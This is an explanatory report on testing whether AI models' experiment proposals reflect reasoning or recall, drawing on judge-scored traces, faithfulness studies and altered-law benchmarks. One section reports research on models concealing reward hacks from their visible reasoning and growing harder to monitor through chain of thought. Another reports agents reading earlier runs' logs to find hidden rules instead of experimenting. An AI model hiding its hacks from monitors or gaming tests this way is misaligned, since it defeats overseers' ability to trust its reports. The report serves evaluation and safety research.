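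- **Predictive reasoning:** the model describes how the results would differ between mechanisms.

Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored each step of 1,200 traces as 0, 1 or 2. The traces came from the ten models under test, 120 from each. Both judges were among those ten, so the researchers discarded the scores each judge gave its own traces.

Nearly all the models did well at updating beliefs, and most could name a difference between mechanisms, but they varied much more in designing experiments and predicting results. For example, traces from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 covered nearly the same mechanisms, including one in which the catalyst must bind a second substrate molecule before any product forms. Gemini proposed equal, small amounts of substrate and catalyst. The first binding step would then use up most of the substrate, so the reaction should stall under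 that mechanism and continue under the others. Mistral correctly identified that two other mechanisms differed in whether activation could reverse, but it proposed adding product, which has no direct part in that difference, and did not specify a measurement that would distinguish the two. The judges gave Gemini full marks on all four steps and Mistral 1 out of 2 on each of the last two.

Across the ten models, scores for these two steps rose with accuracy. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order, was 0.92 for designing experiments (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00) and 0.74 for predicting results (0.22 to 0.96). The intervals are wide because there are only ten models.

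Two researchers with chemistry expertise then scored 60 of the traces without knowing which model had written them. Their rankings of the models correlated with the judges' at 0.86 and 0.92 for predicting results. For designing experiments, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the interval for the lower one included zero. On individual traces, the experts agreed with each other about designs (0.73) more than either agreed with the judges (0.41 and 0.54). The design score, which best tracks accuracy, therefore has weaker expert support than the prediction score. The sample contained no design that both judges had scored 0, so it could not show whether the judges recognise a thoroughly bad one.

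Even a perfect correlation between models would be weak evidence about a single proposal, because a more capable model may write better arguments and choose better experiments without the arguments producing the choices. Kuroki and colleagues came closer to testing whether the arguments produce the choices by giving nine models a revised prompt, which spelled out the four steps and asked for contrasting predictions for each leading mechanism.

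| Model | Accuracy with the ordinary prompt | Accuracy with the four-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 54.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 47.0% | 51.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.5% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 41.0% |

The judges' average score for predicting results rose for all nine models, but accuracy fell for seven and rose for two. On reactions with valid results under both prompts, the changes in accuracy ranged from −5.5 to +4.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. The intervals extend roughly eight points either side of each estimate, so a modest benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The judges read the argument without seeing how informative the experiment turned out to be,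 so they could not have noticed that the experiments did not measurably improve.

In another trial, the two Gemini models received only the labels M1 to M20 and the fits, with no description of any mechanism. This ruled out arguments about a second substrate molecule, because the labels don't show which mechanism, if any, involves one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 57.5% to 44.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro only went from 61.0% to 60.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore didn't need the kind of argument that had earned it full marks to get good results, though it may still have used such arguments when it could. Kuroki and colleagues point out that both models explored more widely without the descriptions, which suggests they switched strategies.

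In all of this, the models only had to choose three concentrations, and the rival mechanisms were already listed. They did not have to think of a mechanism or name an assay.

### Mapping what agents do with evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with more than 25,000 agent runs in eight domains. Some tasks are routine, such as setting up a molecular simulation, while others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. The task closest to choosing an assay simulates a classic chemistry exercise, in which the agent identifies unknown metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, heating, or holding a sample in a flame. The hardest version has 15 or more candidate ions, some of which react alike, and the sample is small enough that wasting tests puts the agent at a disadvantage.

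The researchers turned a sample of the traces into graphs. They had a model label the steps in each trace as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer. The same model then drew arrows between related steps, for example from a result to the hypothesis it contradicted, and supplied a supporting quotation for every label and arrow. The researchers could then search the graphs for patterns such as untested claims, which appear as hypotheses with no test attached, and ignored evidence, which appears as a result with no arrow leading from it.

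Agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and made untested claims in 53%. In 26% of traces they revised a belief after a result refuted it, and in only 7% did they use several independent tests to assess one hypothesis. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents can carry out scientific workflows but don't show the patterns of scientific reasoning.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all older than today's best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own. On a sample of 25 traces, people agreed with its labels 95.7% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. That is good evidence that the labels describe the text correctly.

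The text may not accurately describe the agent's reasoning. An agent may use a result without mentioning it again, in which case the graph would show the evidence as ignored. The figures give some reason to suspect this. The graphs show ignored evidence more often in routine domains (82%) than in hypothesis-driven ones (60%), although the best agents had nearly perfect scores on the simpler routine tasks. Many of those results, such as a confirmation that a file had loaded, probably needed no comment.

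The two studies seem to disagree about how often models update their beliefs. In 71% of traces, the agents in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues never did so, while the models in the kinetics study scored close to the maximum for updating. Model age cannot fully explain the difference, because both studies included GPT-4o. The tasks also differed. The kinetics program ranked the mechanisms after every round, and the prompt had a field for the plausible ones, so a model could update its stated beliefs by copying the top of a list. An agent testing for metal ions had to work out for itself what a white precipitate ruled out. A trace can therefore look more or less scientific depending on what the task requires the model to write.

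### Why a good argument is weak evidence

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reports what led to the model's answer. An argument for a cycloheximide chase can be unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

The model may have recalled the argument along with the assay. The usual justification for the chase contains most of what the judges in the kinetics study looked for: a difference between the rival explanations, an experiment that tests it and a contrasting result. A memorised justification could therefore score as well as one the model worked out.

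The model may also have chosen the experiment before it wrote the argument. Researchers usually test for this by planting a hint. In one version, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The tester then adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, picked at random. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the tester checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran tests of this type in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it.

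*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* criticizes hint tests, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint and that looking for the hint's words can mislead. Other researchers cut the trace short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, then check whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and finds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a result from multiple-choice questions may not hold for experimental proposals.

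Proposals raise a further difficulty because the influence in question, how often an assay appears in published work, comes from the model's training. A tester can't remove it the way they could remove a hint from a prompt, so there is no run without it for comparison.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes using a trace to learn which steps a model took from using it to learn why the model gave its answer. A trace that contains calculations of both half-lives is good evidence that the model calculated them, but it may be little evidence of whether the half-lives determined the choice of assay.

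Wang (2026) goes further in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, arguing that most reasoning takes place in a model's internal states and that the written text is only a partial view of it. His evidence includes the finding that researchers can sometimes tell from those states whether an answer will be correct before the model has written out the relevant reasoning. He accepts that the text deserves more trust when a task requires written step-by-step work. A model can usually name a familiar assay for a familiar question without such work.

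### Pressure on the text

A model may also learn to write what its graders like. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training can make reasoning traces less informative. Developers may reward a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its reasoning, or accidentally include the reasoning in what they grade. Rewarding only the final answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

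Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a measurement of this effect from Google's safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's visible thoughts. During the run, the model found more reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, and the share of hacks it left out of its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the thoughts to the graders, the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate.

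This is a reason for caution when Ríos-García and colleagues propose their framework as a way for developers to train models on the reasoning process itself. A model trained this way might learn to test its hypotheses and use its evidence, or it might learn to write text that a grader would label as doing so.

The outlook for monitoring models through their written reasoning has worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning contained, and called this good news for monitoring. But in November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined both this control and models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. Better initial training on text and some changes in architecture improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training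 on text written by other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that models which predict text better can do more work without writing it down.

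Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model. It was also the most accurate model in the kinetics study, and its trace served as the example of a strong argument. Nothing indicates that it shaped its arguments to suit the judges, but this is harder to rule out for Gemini than for the other models.

Traces remain useful for other purposes. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. Developers may also be able to partly repair traces that have become less informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. It helped in three models with damaged traces, and in undamaged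 models it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. It would do less to expose recall, because a reader can already tell exactly which assay the model is about to propose from a memorised explanation of why the chase works.

For the same reason, a trace is better evidence of a fault than of a good choice. If a model writes that cycloheximide will stop the synthesis of Cox1, the reader has found a specific false belief, whatever produced it. A correct statement may still have been recalled, or written to justify a choice the model had already made.

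### Predicting the results before the experiment

Besides asking for an argument, a tester can have the model predict the result under each rival hypothesis before the experiment runs, and then check those predictions. Wang similarly says that studies of reasoning in models should make clear in advance which result would count against which hypothesis.

The judges in the kinetics study used a scale that rewarded specific and contrasting predictions but did not require anyone to check whether they came true. A simulator can check predictions directly by running the proposed experiment under all 20 mechanisms and comparing each outcome with the one the model described.

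The table applies the demand to the drug that halves the amount of a protein. Each pair of figures gives the result if the drug slows synthesis, then if it speeds degradation. The blot and molecule-count figures are for drug-treated cells at steady state, and the chase figures are the share of protein left after eight hours.

| Proposal | Model's prediction | Correct prediction | What the tester learns |
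|---|---|---|---|
| Western blot, ordinary protein | 500 or 500 molecules | 500 or 500 molecules | The experiment cannot separate the rivals |
| Count of single molecules, ordinary protein | 500 or 250 molecules | 500 or 500 molecules | The model made a slip about degradation |
| Cycloheximide chase, Cox1 | 45% or 20% | About 100% under both | The model wrongly expects cycloheximide to stop synthesis |
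| Cycloheximide chase, ordinary protein | 45% or 20% | 45% or 20% | The predictions are correct, but the choice may still be recalled |

A reader can tell from the model's own figures, before any lab work, that the blot is useless for this purpose. Finding out that the predictions for Cox1 are wrong takes either an experiment or someone who knows how mitochondria make protein.

The predictions must include numbers. Suppose the model predicts only that treated and untreated cells will lose Cox1 at the same rate if the drug slows synthesis, and that treated cells will lose it faster if the drug speeds degradation. Mitochondria keep making Cox1 in both groups, so the level stays flat in both. The matching rates seem to confirm slower synthesis, so if the drug actually speeds degradation, the model and its reader will reach the wrong conclusion. A prediction that 45% of the Cox1 would remain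 would fail, because about 100% does.

A real experiment tests only part of what the model stated. If the drug slows synthesis, the result tests only the first figure in each pair. The table's mistake about counting single molecules concerns only faster degradation, so an experiment with a drug that slows synthesis would not reveal it. To check the second figure, the tester can calculate it from the rate equation or repeat the measurement with a compound already known to speed the protein's degradation.

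Noise further weakens any single check. If a model gives a 0.9 probability to a result whose real probability is 0.5, the result will occur half the time. Over five independent experiments of this kind, all five predicted results would occur about 3% of the time, compared with 59% if 0.9 were accurate. A tester therefore needs predictions for many proposals before judging how reliable the predictions are.

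The last row of the table contains the main weakness. A model could recall the cycloheximide chase, propose it, and only then work out that 45% or 20% of the protein should remain. Its predictions would all be correct but would not have influenced its choice of assay. Correct predictions show that the model can derive what each rival hypothesis implies, which a reasoned proposal requires, but they don't show that it used this reasoning to choose the assay.

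Comparing a model's predictions with the experiment it chooses gives better evidence. Suppose a model learns that the protein is Cox1, predicts that about 100% of it will remain under either explanation, and proposes the cycloheximide chase anyway. By the model's own figures, the chase can't distinguish the two explanations, so proposing it is strong evidence of recall. The tester can see this conflict without running any experiment.

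A tester could look for such conflicts deliberately. In one session, the model proposes an experiment. In another, it predicts the results of the blot, the two kinds of chase and a measurement of messenger RNA under each rival explanation. The tester uses those figures to calculate which experiment the model should have preferred, then compares it with the one the model proposed. The sessions are separate because asking for predictions can change what a model writes, as the four-step prompt did. One match could be luck or habit, but matches across versions of the problem that call for different experiments would be evidence that the proposals depend on the predictions.

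A wrong prediction does not prove that the model recalled the assay, because the model may only lack a fact. A model that reasoned carefully from the textbook account would predict that about 100% of Cox1 remains after eight hours with cycloheximide. The experiment might instead show 67% if mitochondrial synthesis shut down partway through, as it did for Karniely and colleagues.

In another approach, the model states the likely results of each available experiment under each rival hypothesis, and a program calculates the expected information gain and chooses the experiment. This guarantees that the choice depends on the predictions, as it did in King's robot scientist Adam. But the model can still recall those predictions instead of reasoning them out. If it gave stock figures for a cycloheximide chase on Cox1, the program would calculate a gain of about 0.53 bits for the chase and choose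 it over a Western blot, although both would provide almost no information.

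## Worlds whose laws differ from the textbook

Because a tester can't remove what a model learned in training, researchers set problems in which that knowledge gives the wrong answer. They do this by building an altered world, a simulated system whose laws deliberately differ from those in textbooks. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) gives the example of gravity that weakens with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Doubling the distance then leaves 35% of the force, instead of the 25% that Newton's law predicts. A model can find the new exponent by measuring the force at several distances, but it will be wrong if it recites Newton's law.

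Changing the law is a reversal, an edit that makes a different answer correct. If a model does well under the textbook law and badly under the altered one, it may have been reciting. But the altered problem may also be harder, and much of the debate about these tests is over which explanation is correct.

### Altered arithmetic and a shuffled alphabet

Researchers used this method on other tasks before applying it to scientific laws. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents 11 pairs of tasks in which the procedure stays the same and a rule changes. One pair is two-digit addition in base 10 and in other bases. In base 9, 35 + 26 is 62, because 5 + 6 makes one nine with two left over. A model that defaults to base 10 answers 61. Other pairs use a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and chess openings in which the knights and bishops have swapped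 places.

A model could fail an altered task because it overlooked or misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added comprehension checks, much simpler questions whose answers differ under the old and new rules. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 10 comes after 8.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that only work under the usual conditions. They noted that this inference requires the two versions to be about equally hard. The comprehension checks can't establish that. A person who knows that 10 follows 8 in base 9 will still add more slowly and make more mistakes than in base 10, even if they understand addition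 and aren't just reciting memorized sums.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) made this objection with data in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They were replying to two groups that had found that GPT models did badly on letter puzzles when the alphabet was shuffled. In one puzzle, *q a h v* becomes *q a h m*, and the solver must change *k w b f* in the same way. In the shuffled alphabet, *m* comes two places after *v* and *t* comes two places after *f*, so the answer is *k w b t*. Solving the puzzle requires counting letter positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were poor at counting.

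When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and solved the puzzles about as well as people did. It did equally well with a newly shuffled alphabet, so it had not memorised the answers. GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when they required extending a sequence in steps of two, and in those nine it had not used code to check the step size. These results suggest that the earlier failures came largely from errors in counting.

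Webb and colleagues also let GPT-4 write out its reasoning when it had access to code, but told it to give only its answer when it didn't. Some of the improvement may have come from writing out the reasoning. Either way, the original drop in scores did not show that GPT-4 was unable to recognize the analogy.

### Classic laws and their altered versions

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with scientific laws. It uses 20 classic relations, such as Ohm's law and the period of a pendulum, and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff, and none of these papers came out before the cutoff of any of the nine models tested. Each relation has an original and an altered version, with the same inputs, ranges and measurements.

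The models worked under three conditions. With no data, they had only the problem description, and their score is the prior-only baseline. With fixed data, they received four measurements that the researchers had chosen. In the third condition, they chose their own experiments, and before each one they had to state at least two hypotheses and predict the result under each.

In the main task, a model must write the formula from scratch. Zhao and colleagues call a run a weak success if the formula's predictions fall within a set tolerance on every hidden test input. Strict success also requires the formula to match the true one exactly.

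With fixed data, the paper reports average strict success of 58.6% on the classic laws and zero on their altered versions. For the recent laws, it reports 21.3% on the originals and 8.9% on the altered versions. The model-by-model scores in the paper's tables average slightly lower, at 52.4% for the classic laws, 17.0% for the recent laws and 8.6% for the altered recent laws. Every model scored zero on the altered classic laws. This report's table uses the model-by-model scores.

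| Laws | Nine models, four fixed measurements: exact formula | Nine models, four fixed measurements: accurate predictions | GPT-6 Astra, own experiments: exact formula | GPT-6 Astra, own experiments: accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, original | 52.4% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Classic, altered | 0% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| Recent, original | 17.0% | 52.5% | 19.4% | 100% |
| Recent, altered | 8.6% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 98.6% |

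Models can often succeed on the classic laws by recall. With no data, they made accurate predictions in 49% of runs on average and wrote the exact formula in 30%. On the altered versions, no model did either without data.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting the altered ones. The last two columns make this unlikely for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model they tested. When it chose its own experiments in the altered classic worlds, it found the exact formula in 1.7% of runs and made accurate predictions in 95%. The researchers had checked that the original formula fails the accuracy test in its altered world, so Astra can't have been reciting the textbook formula in the accurate runs. Its formulas fit the altered worlds but usually differed in form from the true ones. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials, which can follow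 a curve closely without having its true form. Much of the gap between Astra's exact and accurate scores therefore comes from the algebraic form of its formulas.

The drop with fixed data may come from the small number of measurements. Algebra doesn't explain it, because accurate predictions also fell, from 83.5% to 13.7%. In the textbook, a pendulum's period grows with the square root of its length and doesn't depend on its mass. The altered version has three changes: the period also grows with the fourth root of the mass, a further exponent of 1.2 applies, and an extra term combines length and mass. Someone who knows the textbook law needs few measurements to confirm it, but four may not be enough to discover all three changes, even for someone willing to give up the textbook law.

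Some of the recent laws have simpler alterations. One such law relates an entropy to a single input, and the altered version only squares that input. A model can therefore score higher on altered recent laws than on altered classic ones even if familiarity with the classic laws does not hinder it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections use different kinds of alteration.

A second task in the benchmark comes closer to equal difficulty. The model receives a formula that contains both the original and the altered law, with an unknown switch, and must work out which law holds. It no longer needs to invent a formula, and one well-placed measurement can be enough to identify the law. With four fixed measurements, the strict scores on the classic laws were as follows.

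| Model | Original law holds | Altered law holds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% |

The first three models followed the measurements about equally well in both worlds. Luna did worse in the altered world, which is better evidence that it favors the textbook law than any drop in the main task. Without data, it succeeded in 83.3% of runs when the original law held and 1.7% when the altered one did, so the original was its usual guess. Given four measurements, it corrected that guess less than half the time. But the altered formulas are longer, and a weaker model may make more mistakes calculating with them.

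### Choosing measurements in an altered world

In *NewtonBench*, Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) had already built a larger set of altered laws by changing operators and exponents in 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones. Easy laws have one or two changes, and the medium and hard levels each add one or two more. An agent experiments by choosing values for the inputs, such as two masses and the distance between them, and reading the output. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that the agent already knows which variables matter, so it only has to find how they combine.

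Each law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simplest setting, the agent sees the law's output directly. In the other two, the law is one part of a larger system, and the prompt supplies the other equations the agent needs. An agent studying gravity, for example, may have to infer the force from the motion of an orbiting body.

GPT-5 did best of the 11 models, getting the right form of equation in 72.9% of tasks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 65.0%. Both models are now more than a year old. The table shows GPT-5's scores without a code tool.

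| | Law on its own | Simple system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy laws | 92.4% | 94.4% | 68.8% |
| Medium laws | 91.7% | 83.3% | 47.2% |
| Hard laws | 83.3% | 65.3% | 29.9% |

Laws further down a column differ more from the textbook and, as Zheng and colleagues note, are also more complicated. Moving along a row keeps the same law but makes it harder to isolate. On the hard laws, GPT-5 scored 53 percentage points lower in the harder setting, although the laws were just as unfamiliar. When the laws were tested on their own, its score fell only 9 points from easy to hard. A score can therefore drop a lot even when recall would help just as much as before.

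Small measurement errors had a similar effect. Adding noise at the lowest level tested, 0.0001, reduced GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 13 to 15%. Giving GPT-4.1 a code tool raised its accuracy from 5.3% to 16.1%, which fits the argument by Webb and colleagues that some failures on altered tasks are failures of calculation. But the tool slightly lowered the scores of stronger models, and GPT-5 fell to 69.6%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that strong models used the tool to refine an early guess instead of exploring further.

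GPT-5's 83.3% on hard laws also suggests that the near-zero exact scores in the study by Zhao and colleagues don't reflect a general inability to find altered formulas. The scoring behind the 83.3% was more lenient, though, because it ignored the values of constants.

In these tasks the agent only adjusts the settings of a given experiment. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith et al., 2026) is more open-ended. Its 22 simulated worlds contain particles that move under an unknown force. Some have hidden particles, a force that changes over time or a preferred direction in space. The agent isn't told which of these to expect, though the prompt includes a warning that the laws may differ from our own. In most worlds the agent can place particles and set them moving, in some it can also set their charges or masses, and it always chooses when to measure. After up to 16 rounds it submits a program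 that predicts the motion and an explanation in words.

An attempt passes if the program's error is below a tenth of the natural variation in the particles' paths and a judge model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them with five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% with five. Newer models have since replaced both.

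Two runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in the same world show how much the choice of measurement mattered. The force in that world switches between attraction and repulsion in a regular cycle. In one run, the agent noticed that the velocities were oscillating, measured over longer times and found the cycle. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant over time and inversely proportional to distance, then measured at shorter and shorter times. An alternating force looks constant over a small enough part of its cycle, so every measurement agreed with the guess and none could have excluded the correct law. The agent became confident and submitted the wrong answer.

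This is the same fault as running another Western blot on the drug-treated cells, where both explanations predict 500 molecules. Wiemann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify the runs whose predictions were inaccurate in the 11 public worlds. It attributed 8 of its own 30 failures, and 1 of GPT-5.5's 20, mainly to experiments that tested only what the leading hypothesis predicted. It attributed most of GPT-5.5's failures to hypotheses that never included the right kind of law (9 runs) or to a program that broke down when particles came very close together (8 runs).

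Some of those breakdowns happened in a world with an ordinary inverse-square force. GPT-5.5 identified the force correctly in four of five runs and still failed, because its program mishandled a particle heading straight for the centre. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model couldn't recognise one of the best-known laws in physics.

Wiemann and colleagues also tested whether the agents' choices of experiment helped. They repeated the task with particles placed at random instead of by the agent, which still saw the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments than with random ones. Claude improved steadily with more rounds, while GPT-5.5's pass rate hardly changed after four. The open models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, which suggests that they gained little from choosing.

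### Five worlds with hidden rules

Most of these tests come from physics, and the agent looks for a single law or force. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a broader test from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. The test has five virtual worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each has about five hidden rules, which produce behaviour that would be completely atypical on Earth. ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they don't end up in training data.

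Their agent system, Albert, runs one language model in several roles. One role explores the world with the available instruments, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, a third picks the hypothesis to test next, and a fourth carries out the experiment without changing the plan. A fifth summarises the record when it grows too long. The cycle repeats for up to 24 hours. Each world has between three and six instruments, so Albert has to choose which one to use as well as how to use it.

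The two best models had different strengths. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every relationship in the causal world, and GPT-5.5 missed one. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three of the five rules, and there were some rules that no model found.

The scoring makes these results look better than those of a typical run. Each model had three runs in each world, and only its best run counted. A system with an even chance of finding each of five rules in any run would find 2.5 on average, but its best run out of three would average about 3.4. Rowstron and Chadha also did not penalize false rules. A model that found three real rules and invented two would tie with one that found three and invented none, although a laboratory would much prefer the second model's report.

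In early runs, agents that could see old logs or shared folders sometimes searched previous attempts for the rules instead of experimenting. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because old logs are relevant evidence and a capable agent will look for evidence. But a run that uses another run's findings doesn't show whether the agent could make the discovery itself, so they closed off the logs and restricted the agents' memory. An invented world prevents a model from recalling the rules from training, but the model can still find them during the test if they are accessible.

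None of the worlds has a version with ordinary laws, so the results can't show how much worse the models do when the laws differ from the textbook. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if models help to write such worlds, the rules may be easy for models to guess.

### Recall, difficulty or trust in known physics

The wrong answers can help explain a drop in score. A model that recites will tend to give the textbook answer, such as 61 for the sum in base 9 or an exponent of 2 for the altered gravity. A model that follows the evidence but finds the problem hard should make more varied mistakes, such as an exponent of 1.7 or the right exponent with a needless extra term. Testers can therefore learn more from how often the wrong answers match the textbook than from the size of the drop.

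A textbook answer needs to be checked against the model's measurements before it is treated as recall. In one of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built, the force comes from an unusual field equation. Qwen3.5's answer was an ordinary inverse-square law, which looks like recall, but the law agreed with the model's measurements. Its predictions were almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation half marks because it missed the unusual equation.

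Testers can also reduce the difference in difficulty, most directly by changing one thing at a time. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a room with normal physics as a control and 14 others that each change one law. Another way is to compare altered laws with unaltered ones that the model can't have memorised. The recent relations used by Zhao and colleagues allow this, and the results show that unfamiliarity by itself greatly reduces accuracy. With fixed data and unaltered laws, accurate predictions fell from 83.5% on the classic laws to 52.5% on the recent ones, though part of that fall may come from the recent laws being more complicated. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives about a problem.

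People or simple programs can provide a further comparison. Webb and colleagues found that people also did worse on the shuffled alphabet when the steps were two letters long instead of one. For the altered pendulum, a useful comparison would be a curve-fitting program with no knowledge of physics. If it could recover the law from the same four measurements, the data were sufficient and the models failed to use them. If it couldn't, the models' score of zero would be only weak evidence about recall.

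A model may also have good reason to trust known physics over a surprising measurement, because in ordinary research such a result is more often an error than a discovery. This defence is weak for the worlds that Zhao and colleagues built, where measurements contain no random noise and the model is told that the laws may differ from familiar ones. It is stronger where the data are noisy. In one world with hidden matter, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and wrongly attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion, a mistake that scientists also make.

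Success is easier to interpret. No model in the study by Zhao and colleagues found an altered law without data, so the successful runs must have used the measurements. This holds even when the altered law is in the literature. Some of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues designed borrow from real physics, such as forces that fade exponentially with distance. A capable model may remember the equation, but it still had to measure the world to know which equation applied. That counts as dependence on the problem under the definition of a reasoned proposal, even if the model recalled the equation.

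Success doesn't show that the model chose its experiments well, because it may just have collected a lot of data. In the recent altered worlds, GPT-6 Astra made accurate predictions after eight or fewer measurements of its own choosing in 30.6% of runs. When the researchers chose the eight measurements, it succeeded in 65.3%. It eventually succeeded in 98.6% of runs, but often needed between 9 and 64 measurements, and sometimes more than 256. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Astra, since a model that keeps checking a correct formula counts as unsuccessful until it submits. But it shows why researchers need to compare a high final score with results from random or preset experiments, as Wiemann and colleagues did. Limiting the number of measurements also helps, as *Gravity-Bench-v1* does in a test that includes altered gravity.

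### From finding a law to proposing an assay

An agent in an altered world gets results after each experiment and can recover from a poor choice. A model that proposes an assay usually has to commit before seeing any result, and can reason only from the prompt's description of the cells and the rival explanations. A laboratory also can't run 256 experiments to make up for badly chosen ones, so each choice matters more.

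The agents in the physics worlds set the values in an experiment that someone else designed, which King would call experiment selection. ARIA's agents also choose between instruments, but from a list of at most six. None of these agents has to come up with a step such as blocking protein synthesis before measuring decay. Good results in these worlds are therefore encouraging, but they don't show that a model would propose good assays.

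The method also works in cell biology, because a tester can invent a law there. In the example of the drug that halves the amount of a protein, by slowing synthesis or speeding degradation, the tester could add to the prompt that cycloheximide completely stops degradation as well as synthesis in these cells. After an eight-hour cycloheximide chase, 100% of the protein would then remain under either explanation, so the standard assay couldn't distinguish them. A researcher could instead give the cells radioactive methionine for half an hour without any inhibitor. With the rates used in the earlier examples, drug-treated cells would contain 50% as much labelled protein as untreated ones if the drug slows synthesis, and 98% if it speeds degradation.

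Unlike the mitochondrial exception, this rule appears in no paper that a model could have learned from. If the model proposes a cycloheximide chase anyway, it has given the one wrong answer we would expect if it were recalling the assay.

The law-finding studies suggest two controls. To check whether the model understood the invented rule, the tester can ask it in a separate session how much protein should remain in these cells eight hours after adding cycloheximide. The second control is for difficulty, since any strange fact might distract a model. The tester replaces the invented rule with an equally strange one that doesn't affect the choice, for example that cycloheximide turns these cells blue without changing how they make or destroy protein. The chase is then the right answer again, and a model that abandons it is reacting to the strangeness of the prompt.

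## Invented and hidden names

A tester can also change only the names, keeping the laws and the problem the same. This is a null edit because the right experiment doesn't change, but it removes a cue that could have prompted the model to give a stock answer.

The gene name TP53 is an example of such a cue. The gene encodes p53, one of the most studied proteins, which helps prevent tumours. Cells control p53 largely by destroying it, so papers about it often include a cycloheximide chase. If a prompt says that a drug lowers p53, the name alone could lead a model to propose the chase, regardless of which explanations it has to compare. Calling the gene G001 removes that association without changing what the gene does or which explanations the model has to compare.

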